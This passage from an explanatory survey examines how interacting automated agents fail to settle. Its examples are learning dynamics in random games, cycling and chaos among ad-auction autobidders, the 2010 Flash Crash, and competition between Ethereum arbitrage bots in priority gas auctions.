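Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, asked whether such failures are rare exceptions. They gave two agents 50 possible moves each and drew the payoff for every combination of moves at random, then kept the payoffs fixed while the agents learned. The learning rule, called experience-weighted attraction, comes from experiments on how people learn to play games. Each agent keeps a score, or "attraction", for every move and updates it with what the move would be expected to earn against the other agent's current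 behaviour:

new attraction = (1 − α) × old attraction + expected payoff

probability of a move = e^(β × its attraction) / (sum of e^(β × attraction) over all moves)

Three parameters largely determine what happens:

- **α** is memory loss. At 0 the agent gives all past rounds equal weight, and at 1 it considers only the latest.
- **β** is the intensity of choice. If two moves have attractions of 2 and 1, the agent chooses the better one 52% of the time when β = 0.1, 73% when β = 1 and 99% when β = 5.
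- **Γ** is the correlation between the two agents' payoffs. At −1, one agent's gain is the other's loss. At 0, their payoffs are unrelated.

With α = 0, and with costs counted as negative payoffs, this is the same rule that the agents on the two routes used.

Galla and Farmer found that agents tended to settle when they forgot quickly and had opposed interests. With long memories and less strongly opposed interests, they usually followed limit cycles or chaotic paths. Agents played some moves often for a while and then almost never, with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁷². Payoffs had quiet periods followed by bursts of large changes, as financial market prices do.

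Galla and Farmer accept that a clever agent could detect a simple cycle and exploit it, as agents did in Arthur's bar simulation. But when many moves change independently, an agent would need an unreasonable amount of data to predict them. Galla and Farmer conjecture that some games are impossible to learn by any method that relies on past results, though they tested only one family of learning rules.

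Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the model to any number of agents, p. When α and β are small, only their ratio matters. For unrelated payoffs and very many moves, the agents settle only if

α/β > √(e(p − 1))

where e is about 2.718. The ratio has to exceed 1.6 for two agents, 4.9 for ten and 16.4 for a hundred. The same expression approximates the size of the whole unstable region for values of Γ between −1 and 0, so this region keeps growing as agents join. When the agents' interests are aligned, adding more of them makes it more likely that several equilibria exist, and the agents settle in one of them.

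The evidence for large groups is almost entirely theoretical. A game with ten agents and ten moves each has a hundred billion payoffs, so Sanders and colleagues could simulate at most five agents, with four moves each. The theory matched the simulations well for two agents with 50 moves and less well for five agents.

The growth also depends on Sanders and colleagues' choice to make payoffs larger as they add agents or moves, which keeps the differences between an agent's moves from averaging out. If payoffs stay the same size, a rough calculation suggests the opposite trend, because with more opponents acting at random, all of an agent's moves earn nearly the same and it has little to react to. Their scaling is reasonable when a larger crowd raises the stakes for everyone, as it does on the two routes, but in many games a larger crowd does not have this effect.

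### Which games are unstable

Games with random payoffs may be a poor guide to shared resources, whose payoffs follow a pattern. In *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games*, Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017) studied the smallest games, with two agents and two moves each, and traced instability to cycles of best responses. In matching pennies, one agent wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ, so after every round the loser would prefer to have played the other side. If each round is worth one point, the agents settle only if β ≤ √(2α − α²). With α = 0.1, for example, agents with β above 0.44 react too strongly to settle and keep adjusting to each other.

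Pangallo and colleagues found that two learning agents competing for a single slot normally settle, with one of them using the slot and the other holding back. Neither then gains by switching. Most of the randomly generated two-move games they examined also have a single obvious solution, and the agents find it. Galla and Farmer's results are therefore a better guide to contests in which each agent's best move depends on outguessing the others.

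Forgetting stabilises matching pennies and the large random games but destabilises the two-route game. With an even split and memory loss α, the limit on a is 8 − 4α, so agents that remember only the latest round overshoot at half the demand that agents with no memory loss do. An owner therefore needs to know what kind of game its agent is playing to tell whether a longer memory will stabilise the system.

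### Automated bidders in advertising auctions

Online advertising depends heavily on learning agents of this sort. An advertiser gives a bidding program a goal, such as getting as many purchases as possible while spending no more than $2 on advertising per purchase, and the program bids in a stream of auctions. *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems* (Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when several such programs compete in second-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

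A program that only has to meet an average target should bid more than an item is worth. In one of Paes Leme and colleagues' examples, a program that bids its true values wins items worth 8 and pays 7. If it multiplies all its bids by 7/6, it also wins an item worth 7 for a price of 8. It has then paid 15 for items worth 15, which just meets the target. Each program therefore controls one number, its multiplier m, and adjusts it continuously:

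dm/dt = (value of the items won) − (price paid for them)

It bids more while it has money to spare and less when it overspends.

Two programs always settle under mild assumptions, although their starting points can determine which equilibrium they reach. With three programs, the bids may keep cycling. Suppose program 1 competes for program 2's favourite item, program 2 for program 3's, and program 3 for program 1's. Each usually wins its own favourite, at a price set by the program competing for it. If program 1 raises its bids, program 2 pays more and has to bid less. This makes program 3's item cheaper, so program 3 bids more, which raises program 1's price and forces it to bid less. The same sequence then repeats with each rise and fall swapped, and the bids follow a limit cycle.

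In simulations, rings of three or five programs cycled, while a ring of four settled with two high and two low bidders. Nine programs in three linked rings moved with two rhythms that never lined up, so the motion never repeated exactly. It was still regular enough to predict, and therefore not chaotic.

Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions*, later showed that chaos is possible too. They designed a market in which the multipliers closely imitate Chua's circuit, an electronic circuit known to be chaotic. The evidence that the imitation is itself chaotic comes partly from numerical tests. They also found chaos in a much simpler market with two bidders and two items, if the programs adjust in steps. Each program values its favourite item at 2 and the other at 1, and both start with the same multiplier:

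new m = m × e^(η(2 − m))

The programs' multiplier m settles at 2 if the learning rate η is below 1, alternates between 1 and 3 at η ≈ 1.1, and becomes chaotic above about 1.6. If the programs never let m fall below 1, the chaos disappears but a cycle of two rounds remains. This limit is sensible because bidding less than an item is worth gains them nothing.

Advertisers might not notice if their programs never settle, because each program still meets its spending target on average as long as the multipliers stay within bounds. In the two-bidder example, the average value of the items to their winners and the auctioneer's revenue were the same with chaos as without it. But in another example, with one bidder and minimum prices, both fell well below their equilibrium levels.

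Whether the programs settle also depends on the type of auction. If winners pay their own bids, the programs converge to m = 1 in any market. When Paes Leme and colleagues mixed the two payment rules in one market, the programs settled once the second-highest bid counted for less than about 85% of the price. They caution that multiplying all bids by the same number may not be the best strategy when winners pay their own bids, so owners might switch to programs that behave differently.

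These results show what can happen in markets built for the purpose, where every item's value stays fixed, but not how often real advertising auctions behave this way.

### Staggered updates, smaller steps and noise

The crowd on the two routes overshoots because everyone reacts at once. If only a random tenth of the agents update in each round, the crowd reacts a tenth as strongly, and for an even split the limit on *a* rises from 8 to 80. If agents instead move one at a time, each to a better route, the potential guarantees that they settle.

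Smaller steps also help in principle. Many learning methods reduce the learning rate over time, for example to 1/√n in round n. With c₁ + c₂ = 1, this makes a roughly N/√n, so an evenly split crowd becomes stable after about (N/8)² rounds. That is about 16,000 rounds for a demand of 1,000, but 16 billion for a demand of a million, or almost 500 years at one round per second. If demand grows as fast as √n, the crowd may never settle. Chotibut and colleagues conclude that shrinking the learning rate does not easily solve the problem.

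The argument applies to agents that choose their learning rates without knowing how large the crowd is. Agents that knew the total demand could set a to 4 from the start, and the crowd would settle almost at once. But total demand depends on the other owners' agents, and perhaps no single owner knows it.

Simulations of wireless networks suggest that the problem also occurs in small groups. Chotibut and colleagues cite work by Appavoo, Gilbert and Tan in which 20 mobile devices chose among three networks. Devices that used multiplicative weights or a related method failed to settle and performed worse than devices that followed a simple greedy rule. Appavoo and colleagues blamed the methods' slow progress towards a stable state.

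Smaller steps would not stop the three bidding programs from cycling, because they already adjust continuously. If all three reacted half as fast, they would follow the same cycle and take twice as long. The same is true of Sato and colleagues' rock-paper-scissors players. In both cases the agents keep moving because they respond to each other's changes, not because they overshoot, and only a change in the rules or in their objectives would stop them.

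Most of the theorems also assume that agents observe exact average payoffs, whereas real agents see the results of individual rounds. Pangallo and colleagues tested this assumption by having agents update after every round. The motion became less regular, but agents that had failed to settle before still failed to settle. Mistakes in the learning process itself have less predictable effects. In *Replicator-mutator dynamics of Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Chakraborty, Agarwal and Chakraborty (2023) found that such mistakes sometimes suppressed chaos and led agents to equilibrium, but limit cycles and chaos could also occur.

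## Automated trading and the Flash Crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5% to 6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly, although no news explained either movement. Programs with different owners did much of the trading, and they reacted to one another faster than anyone could intervene. The futures exchange where the fall began recorded which account made each trade, so researchers could study the crash in unusual detail, but they still disagree about some of its causes.

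### How an order book works

The fall began in the E-mini, a futures contract that lets people bet on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. One contract is worth $50 times the index, which was about $55,000 at the time. All E-mini trades go through a single electronic order book, which lists the prices at which people and programs offer to buy or sell. A trader can add an offer to the book and wait, or send a market order, which accepts the best offers already there.

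Suppose buyers are waiting for 500 contracts at a price of 1,100.00, another 500 at 1,099.75, and so on down in steps of 0.25. A market order to sell 1,200 contracts uses up the first two levels and part of the third, so the best remaining buy offer is at 1,099.50. This drop of 0.50 is the order's price impact. If only 5 contracts were waiting at each price, the same order would use up 240 levels and push the price down by 60 points, or 5.5%.

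Liquidity is how much can be bought or sold quickly without moving the price far. It is a shared resource because each sale uses up buy offers that other sellers then cannot use. Unlike a network link, liquidity can also disappear without anyone using it, because traders can cancel waiting offers at any moment.

Many of the waiting offers come from market makers, who offer to buy and to sell at the same time. A market maker who buys at 1,100.00 and sells at 1,100.25 earns $12.50 per contract. Market makers don't want to keep what they buy, because each contract loses $50 for every point the price falls. They limit how many contracts they hold, and stop buying or start selling as they approach the limit. High-frequency traders, whose programs react within milliseconds, also buy and sell all day while holding very little.

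An inventory limit protects the market maker that uses it. But when far more people want to sell than to buy, all the market makers reach their limits at about the same time and stop buying when sellers most need buyers.

### The events of 6 May

The staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the day in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Traders were already nervous about government debt in Europe. By 2:30 p.m., buy orders in the E-mini order book had fallen from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion.

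Two minutes later a mutual fund company, which officials identified as Waddell & Reed, started to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Its selling program was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The table tracks the E-mini from then on, in New York time.

| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
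|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund's program starts to sell. High-frequency traders are among the first buyers. |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, who have built up about 3,300 contracts, sell about 2,000 of them. The price falls by 3%. |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings. Buy offers shrink to about $58 million, and the price falls another 1.7%. |
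| 2:45:28 | An automatic safeguard stops trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. The price steadies and soon begins to rise. |
| 2:51 | The fund's program finishes while prices are rising rapidly. |
| 3:08 | The price is nearly back to where it was before the drop. |

Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, spread the price fall to the stock market. They bought the cheap E-mini contracts while selling shares, or units of SPY, a fund that tracks the same index.

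A second crisis hit individual shares at about 2:45 p.m., just as the E-mini was about to recover. Many firms that normally offer to buy and sell shares used programs that paused automatically when prices moved too far. Their staff then had to decide whether to keep trading. They told investigators they worried about faulty data, their own losses, and whether the exchanges would cancel trades afterwards. Some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Many firms offered to trade fewer shares or withdrew completely.

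Pausing was sensible for each firm, but together the pauses removed the buyers. Some market makers in shares had a formal duty to keep quoting prices and met it with "stub quotes", token quotes at absurd prices such as one cent. When no real buyers were left, market orders to sell were executed against these quotes. Accenture's shares fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and were back at $39.51 by 2:50. In twenty minutes, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

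### The feedback loop

The joint report describes a loop that connected the fund's program to the high-frequency traders:

1. The program sells contracts, and high-frequency traders buy many of them.
2. The high-frequency traders near their inventory limits and resell, often to one another.
3. Volume rises, although few of the contracts have reached anyone who wants to keep them.
4. The program measures the higher volume and sells faster.

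A simple calculation shows how strong this loop can be. Let V be the volume in one minute, B the volume that has nothing to do with the fund, and k the number of trades that follow from each contract the fund sells, including the sale itself. Then

next V = B + 0.09 × k × V

If nobody resells, k is 1 and volume settles about 10% above B. If each contract changes hands six times, volume settles at more than twice B, and the fund sells more than twice as fast as it would at B. If k exceeds 1/0.09, or about 11, volume keeps growing until something else stops it. This is only an illustration, since the real k would have changed from minute to minute, but it shows why volume was a poor guide to how much the market could absorb.

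Falling prices added a second loop. As buyers withdrew, each sale had a larger price impact, and the larger drops made more buyers withdraw.

The speed of the sale alone does not explain the crash. The program sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause. It sold the other 40,000 in the six minutes afterwards, more than twice as fast, yet the price rose because buyers had returned. Within the previous year, the same fund had made a sale at least as large, partly by hand and partly with programs that took price and time into account, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

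### Whether high-frequency traders caused the crash

In a June 2010 survey, more than 80% of US retail financial advisers named overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading as the main contributors to volatility on the day of the Flash Crash.

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, tested this view with the exchange's audit trail, which identifies the buying and selling accounts in every E-mini trade. They compared 6 May with the three days before it and sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how they traded. Intermediaries were accounts that bought and sold throughout the day but kept their holdings small. They classed the 16 most active intermediaries as high-frequency traders and the rest, about 190 on an average day, as market makers. Fundamental buyers and sellers were accounts whose holdings changed over the day by at least 15% of the volume they traded.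 Most of the remaining volume came from "opportunistic" traders, a group that probably included the arbitrageurs.

The researchers identified the intermediaries from the three earlier days only, so the crash itself could not affect which accounts counted as intermediaries.

Over the four days, high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and market makers never held more than 1,500. While prices fell on 6 May, fundamental sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than fundamental buyers bought. At those levels, the intermediaries could absorb less than a fifth of the difference. Opportunistic traders bought most of it, probably while selling shares.

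Kirilenko and colleagues examined how the intermediaries' holdings changed with the price from second to second. This relationship was clearly different during the crash for the market makers, but it did not change significantly for the high-frequency traders while prices fell. According to slides presenting the study, high-frequency traders did not cause the Flash Crash.

There is good evidence that high-frequency traders did not start the crash, but weaker evidence that they did not make it worse. They normally bought as the price rose and sold as it fell, whereas market makers did the opposite. They kept to this pattern on 6 May, so they sold into a collapse, and the price dropped much further while they sold their 2,000 contracts. Their unchanged behaviour does not rule out a contribution, because a fixed rule can work well every day until many agents reach their limits together. The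 audit trail contains only completed trades, so Kirilenko and colleagues could not see who cancelled their offers.

### Spoofing, fragmented markets and late data

In 2015, the US government accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel in order to mislead other traders. According to the complaint, his program typically kept 600 contracts for sale at each of four price levels. These levels were a few steps away from the best price, so the orders gave the impression of heavy selling to come but were unlikely to be filled.

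Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, used the full order book to estimate how such orders affect the price. Across 34 days, an extra 2,400 contracts for sale at those levels lowered the price by about 0.0135 basis points (hundredths of a percent) over the next five seconds, whereas the E-mini had fallen by about 500 basis points. The effect was statistically significant only if the sample included the day of the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing in 2016, but his orders alone are very unlikely to have brought the market down. Aldrich and colleagues could not rule out that some programs monitored the book for such orders and withdrew because of them.

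Another explanation is that the links between markets failed. The E-mini trades on one exchange, while shares and SPY trade on many. Menkveld and Yueshen, whose study both Aldrich and Kirilenko cite, found that arbitrage between the E-mini and SPY broke down about a minute before the pause. Some of the traders who had been buying the E-mini then stopped.

Aldrich and colleagues suspect that the cause was arbitrageurs reaching their inventory limits. In a normal market, an arbitrageur who buys the E-mini and sells SPY can soon reverse both trades, but on 6 May the price moved only one way, and the positions piled up. A technical failure was probably not the cause, because they found that until the pause, offers for SPY on the Nasdaq exchange still responded to E-mini prices within 7 to 8 milliseconds. If so, inventory limits constrained first the intermediaries in the E-mini and then the traders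 who connected it to the rest of the market.

Aldrich and colleagues also noticed that the public record of SPY trades contained increasingly old prices as the crash went on. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began to label the trades as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Old information can destabilise a market, and traders may have withdrawn because they could no longer trust the data. But the heavy trading may equally have caused the delays, and Aldrich and colleagues call their finding tentative.

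The large sale may still have been the trigger, and Aldrich and colleagues found the regulators' account consistent with the order-book data. But nobody can rerun the day without the sale to test this, and the programs' instructions are not public.

### Crashes that last less than a second

Much smaller crashes are common. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, searched US share prices from 2006 to 2011 for cases where a price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8%, all within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 cases, more than ten per trading day across the market, with about as many crashes as upward spikes.

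The sizes of events lasting more than a second followed a power law, a pattern common in financial prices over longer periods. When Johnson and colleagues included shorter events, the pattern broke down at about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for spikes. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to notice a checkmate. They concluded that the market changes abruptly at this time scale, from a mixed phase in which people can still respond to an all-machine phase in which only programs set prices.

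One explanation for the change uses a version of the minority game in which agents can sit out. A program that must act within milliseconds has to be simple, so it can use only a few past price movements. With a memory of three movements, there are only 16 sufficiently different strategies, so 100 programs would average about six per strategy. The programs then crowd into the same strategies, as agents with short memories do in the standard game, and prices swing widely. In the model, adding agents that use the opposite of the most popular strategies reduced the extreme movements to about a tenth of their size, though nobody has tried this in a real market.

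The timing is good evidence that people do not respond during these events, but it does not show that programs start them by crowding. A single large market order from a person can sweep through a thin order book in milliseconds. An earlier study by a group at the University of Duisburg-Essen found that single large orders triggered 60% of the events in 2007 and 2008, although its data were accurate only to the second.

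*Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025), a later study by the same group, used more precise data on 100 heavily traded US shares in each year and found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. Of the 2021 events, 444 occurred in American Airlines shares on a single day, when traders who had bet against certain shares rushed to buy them back.

Three findings suggest that thin order books matter most. The largest price jumps tended to follow small amounts of trading. The gap between the best buying and selling prices widened before the events began. Most events occurred shortly after the market opened or after it closed, when the book contains fewer offers. Henrichs and colleagues argue that it makes little difference whether people or programs are trading, since both can cancel offers and send market orders.

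This explanation is more direct than crowding because it rests on measurements of liquidity rather than on a match between a model and the sizes of events. It does not explain why the offers disappeared. If many market-making programs cancel at once because they use similar rules, that is also correlated behaviour. Price data cannot show why the offers disappeared, and Henrichs and colleagues do not exclude other mechanisms.

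### Market ecology

Johnson's model takes the number of agents using each strategy as given. Doyne Farmer asked how that number changes as investors move money into strategies that have been profitable. He compared trading strategies to biological species, with the money invested in a strategy as its population size. Each strategy profits from price errors left by the others, so its profit depends on how much money is invested in it and in the others.

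Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer (2020), in *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction*, simulated a market for one stock with three strategies. Value investors buy when the price is below their estimate of what the stock is worth. Trend followers buy after the price has risen and sell after it has fallen. Noise traders buy and sell largely at random. In each period, roughly a day, a strategy's wealth changes with its return:

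new wealth = old wealth × (1 + f × return)

With f = 1, strategies simply keep their profits and losses. A higher f means that investors also move money towards successful strategies.

All three strategies earn about 2% a year when noise traders have 43% of the wealth, value investors 34% and trend followers 23%. The next table shows how annual returns change near this equilibrium, in percentage points, if one strategy's share of the wealth rises by one percentage point.

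| Effect on the return of | More noise traders | More value investors | More trend followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise traders | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Value investors | +0.27 | −0.11 | +0.22 |
| Trend followers | +0.11 | +0.15 | −0.19 |

Each strategy's return falls as the strategy grows and rises as the others grow. Trend following's return falls most, by almost a tenth for each extra point. These effects depend on the mix of strategies. When value investors have 55% of the wealth, they lose from additional trend followers, while trend followers still gain from additional value investors, as a predator gains from more prey.

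In the simulations, money moved towards the equilibrium only very slowly and with large detours. Crowded strategies earn less, which should drive money out of them, but luck hides the differences in returns. Scholl and colleagues illustrate this with the Sharpe ratio, a strategy's average return divided by the standard deviation of its returns. To confirm that a strategy with an annual ratio of 0.6 is better than one with 0.5, an investor would need about (2/0.1)² = 400 years of data.

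The mix of strategies therefore drifts, and it sometimes reaches a point where prices swing violently. The worst episodes came when value investors had just lost a lot of money and trend followers were still rich. In one simulated run of 200 years, the strategies' wealth accounted for 79% of the variation in volatility. Youssefmir and Huberman had seen similar bursts among simulated programs, also after the mix of strategies had drifted during quiet periods.

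The model treats each strategy as a single fund and has no order book, so it is better suited to studying instability over months and years than a five-minute crash. Researchers have rarely tested the approach on real markets, because the tests require records of who traded with whom. Regulators can obtain these records, and Scholl and colleagues suggest using them to watch for dangerous mixes of strategies.

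### Trading halts

An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange caused the five-second pause on 6 May. It stops trading when waiting orders would otherwise move the E-mini price more than 6 points in one cascade. Traders can still add, change or cancel orders during the pause. The exchange then restarts trading with an auction, as it does at the start of a trading day.

When an exchange stops all trading, nobody can sell while potential buyers decide whether to buy. The pauses that share-trading firms had built into their own programs work differently, because a paused program's buy offers disappear while everyone else can go on selling.

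The E-mini's price stopped falling as soon as trading reopened, and the regulators found that buying interest had increased during the pause. This suggests that the pause helped, but it is only one event. Aldrich and colleagues doubt that the pause was enough on its own. The largest gaps between E-mini and SPY prices appeared after it, from about 2:46:30, and SPY offers did not respond normally to the E-mini again until about 2:55. The pause also did not prevent the second crisis, in shares. They continued to trade on other exchanges, and many reached their most extreme prices only after the E-mini had reopened.

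The SEC responded by introducing automatic trading halts for each stock in the S&P 500. These would address the one-cent trades more directly, but the events of 6 May suggest that markets trading closely related products also need to coordinate their halts.

### The speed race and batch auctions

By 2010, trading firms were spending heavily to be slightly faster than their rivals. Aldrich and colleagues measured how quickly offers on Nasdaq, in New Jersey, responded to price changes in Chicago. The shortest delay fell from 7–8 milliseconds in May 2010 to 4–7 milliseconds in August 2011, after firms began to use a new fibre-optic cable and microwave links.

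A small speed advantage is valuable because exchanges process orders one at a time. Suppose a market maker offers to sell at 1,100.25 and news makes the contract worth 1,101. The market maker tries to cancel while ten other traders try to buy. If all eleven are equally fast, the cancellation arrives first one time in eleven. Otherwise, the buyer whose order arrives first gains 0.75 points, or $37.50 per contract, at the market maker's expense. Market makers who expect such losses will offer fewer contracts or charge more.

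Kirilenko and colleagues found signs of this practice, known as sniping. On the days before the crash, high-frequency traders made about 34% of the purchases that accepted the lowest waiting sell offer. Their share rose to 58% for the last hundred contracts before a price increase and dropped to 15% for the first hundred after it.

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame market design for the race among trading firms to be fastest. They found that the prices of closely related products stop moving together over very short intervals, which constantly creates chances for sniping, or trading against outdated quotes before they can be changed. Competition had made firms faster without making these chances rarer or less profitable.

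Their remedy is the frequent batch auction. The exchange collects orders for perhaps a tenth of a second, then carries out all possible trades at a single price. A rival who is one millisecond faster than the market maker benefits only if news arrives in one particular millisecond out of the hundred. If ten traders want the same outdated offer, they have to outbid one another, which pushes the price towards 1,101 and leaves them little profit.

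In a letter to the CFTC, Budish and colleagues argued that market makers would offer larger quantities under batch auctions, which should make small flash crashes less likely. This fits the evidence that ultrafast events occur when few offers are waiting, but it is a prediction from theory, not a result from a market that made the change. Batch auctions would probably not have prevented the crash of 6 May, because the excess of sellers built up over thirteen minutes and intermediaries with the same inventory limits could not have absorbed it in an auction either.

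The single price is as important as the batching. Blockchains also process transactions in batches, but the order within a batch still affects who profits, so bots compete for the best positions by offering higher fees.

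## Bots on open platforms: blockchains, Wikipedia and radio spectrum, 2001 to 2026

Some platforms, unlike stock and futures exchanges, publish a record of what each program does. Anyone can look up what an arbitrage bot did on a blockchain or what an editing bot changed on Wikipedia. The US military's research agency also ran a public contest in which separately built radio networks had to share one band.

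### Why an early place in a block is scarce

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together without a central operator. New transactions enter it in batches called blocks. On Ethereum, a blockchain that can also run programs, a new block appeared about every 15 seconds in 2019. Transactions waited in a public pool until they were added to a block. Whoever built the next block, known as the miner, collected the fees. Miners often sorted the waiting transactions by fee, highest first (Rasheed, Desai and colleagues, 2024, *MEV Ecosystem Evolution From Ethereum 1.0*).

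Some programs on Ethereum are exchanges. Suppose one person on an exchange offers to sell a token for 2 ether, Ethereum's currency, and another offers to buy it for 3. A bot can buy and resell the token in a single transaction, which either completes both trades or cancels both, so the bot risks only its fee. A block has room for many of these transactions, but only the first succeeds, earning its bot 1 ether. The other bots' transactions fail, and their owners still pay for the computing work.

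The fee is the computing work, measured in units called gas, times a price per unit that the sender chooses. This gas price is usually quoted in gwei, or billionths of an ether. A sender can replace a waiting transaction with one that offers a higher price, so two bots that want the same opportunity can keep outbidding each other until the block arrives. *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) calls these contests priority gas auctions.

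### A duel of 85 bids

On 15 November 2018, someone offered to buy an obscure token called Free Coin at ten times its market price, apparently by mistake. A bot could buy the tokens for 0.14 ether and sell them for 0.93, a profit of 0.79 ether, or about $267. Two bots competed for this profit. The table shows some of their bids, in gwei per unit of gas.

| Seconds | Bot A | Bot B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000 | 25.10 | |
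| 1.593 | | 25.00 |
| 1.624 | | 28.75 |
| 1.679 | 28.81 | |
| 4.949 | 134.02 (won) | |
| 5.599 | | 133.76 (lost) |
| 13.416 | 7,716.48 | |
| 13.759 | | 8,856.24 |

Bot A sent 42 bids in 13.4 seconds and bot B sent 43 in 12.1 seconds. The block included the bids they had made about five seconds in, so their later bids had no effect. Bot A won by 0.26 gwei. It paid a fee of $5.13 and kept about $262, while bot B paid about $1.50 for its failed attempt.

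By the end, bot B had reason to bid more than it could gain, because losing would have cost it more than winning. If it had won with 8,856 gwei and used as much gas as bot A did, it would have paid 1.00 ether for a gain of 0.79, a loss of 0.21. A failed attempt at its previous bid of 7,701 gwei would have cost about 0.26 ether. Daian and colleagues compare this to the "dollar auction", a game in which the losers also have to pay, so bidders can end up offering more than a dollar for a dollar.

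Faster bots had an advantage, as in the stock market's speed race, and bots' delays shrank over the years. A bot that raises its bid on a fixed schedule can even beat one that waits to see each rival bid and then tops it, if the reacting bot's information arrives too late.

### The cooperative pattern and the threat to the ledger

Daian and colleagues used six computers around the world to record bids for nine months. They estimated that this simple kind of arbitrage had earned at least $6 million in total. Most opportunities attracted only one bot. Across 138,948 trades, the winning bot typically kept 65% of the opportunity's value as profit.

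When bots did compete, they tended to raise their bids by small amounts. Ethereum's most widely used software forwarded a replacement bid only if it was at least 12.5% higher than the sender's last one. Over time, most bots settled on raises of 12.5% or 15%, and both bots in the duel averaged 15%.

Daian and colleagues interpret this as a move towards cooperation. In their model, two bots take turns making the smallest permitted raise. The block arrives at a random moment, so each bot has a chance of being ahead when it does, and the winner pays less if the block comes early. If one bot bids too soon or too high, the other immediately bids so much that neither can profit. This threat makes turn-taking an equilibrium if the bots see each other's bids quickly enough, which they did at the measured delay of about 0.1 seconds. The pattern resembles the tacit collusion of pricing programs that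 punish price cuts, except that here the miners lose out.

The small raises are well documented, but they are weak evidence of cooperation, because a bot trying only to stay just ahead of its rival would also make the smallest raise it could. Daian and colleagues do not claim that the bots cooperated perfectly, since bots that did would share out the opportunities and never bid against each other.

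Miners could also take the money themselves, because they decided the order of transactions and could insert their own. Daian and colleagues introduced the term "miner extractable value", or MEV, for what a miner can gain this way. An error in an exchange's pricing formula let a bot earn 101.6 ether in one block, for which the miner's standard reward was 3 ether. When MEV is that large, a miner might earn more by replacing a finished block than by adding the next one.

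A miner with enough computing power could rewrite older blocks. Suppose a token's price rises from $1 to $3 on a day when people trade $1 million of it through an automated exchange. An attacker who rebuilds that day's blocks could take the buyer's side of every trade at the old price and gain $2 million. In March 2019, renting enough computing power for 24 hours would have cost about $1.78 million, leaving a profit of about $220,000.

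This was a calculation rather than an observed attack, and Daian and colleagues found no sign that bots were colluding with miners. The rental price stopped mattering in 2022, when Ethereum replaced miners with validators. Validators put up a deposit and can lose part of it for misconduct.

### Auctions behind closed doors

Arbitrage bots on Ethereum now mostly send their bids privately to specialised firms called builders. Each builder assembles a complete block and offers the validator a payment for choosing it. This auction takes place about every 12 seconds and can involve up to 5,000 candidate blocks, but the public ledger shows only the winning block.

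Canidio and Pahari (2025), in *Becoming Immutable*, obtained 15,097 candidate blocks that had lost the auction, from about eight minutes of December 2024. They found that 21% of ordinary users' transactions appeared in some candidate blocks but not in the winning one, and so had to wait for a later block. About 30% of these transactions had reached only one builder, which then lost the auction. The software used to send transactions often determines which builders receive them, so many users probably didn't know about this risk.

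Two arbitrage bots sent about a third of the transactions in the sample. Some users' trades succeeded in certain candidate blocks and failed in others. These trades were about 18% less likely to succeed in blocks where the bots were trading the same pair of assets in the same direction. The sample covers only eight minutes, which is too short to estimate reliably how often this happens, but the comparison is unusually good because it shows what would have happened to the same trade in different blocks.

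### Bots that search by trial and error

Much Ethereum trading has moved to cheaper networks, such as Base, Optimism and Arbitrum, which process transactions themselves and periodically record the results on Ethereum. On each network, one operator orders the transactions, and there is no public pool where bots can look for opportunities. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that bots therefore search on the network itself, by sending a stream of transactions that each check prices and trade only if it is profitable.

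*Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* (Solmaz, Heimbach and colleagues, 2025) found that arbitrage bots used 51% of all gas on Base, 55% on Optimism and 7% on Arbitrum in the first quarter of 2025. On Base and Optimism, they paid less than a quarter of the fees. Only 6.3% of the bots' attempts on Base ended in a trade, compared with 95.8% on Ethereum itself.

Wang, Saraf and colleagues (2026), in *Blockspace Under Pressure*, attribute the volume to bots adding attempts until another would no longer be profitable. If the opportunities in a block are worth $10 and each attempt costs 10 cents, about 100 attempts break even. If the cost drops to 1 cent, about 1,000 do. The bots then use ten times as much capacity without finding any more opportunities.

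This makes it hard to relieve congestion by adding capacity. Base's fees fell sharply after an upgrade to Ethereum in March 2024, and its operator then raised capacity in steps. By June 2025, the gas used by speculative bots had grown 184-fold and all other use 11.4-fold. When Base cut its capacity target from 70 million to 50 million units that month, the bots' use fell by 34% over the next 30 days, but other use also fell, by 24%. Raising the minimum fee targets the bots better, because it discourages attempts that are unlikely to succeed more than it discourages transactions that people value. Base raised its minimum fee in several steps, and the bots' use fell by 28% between October 2025 and February 2026, although Wang and colleagues note that there may have been other causes.

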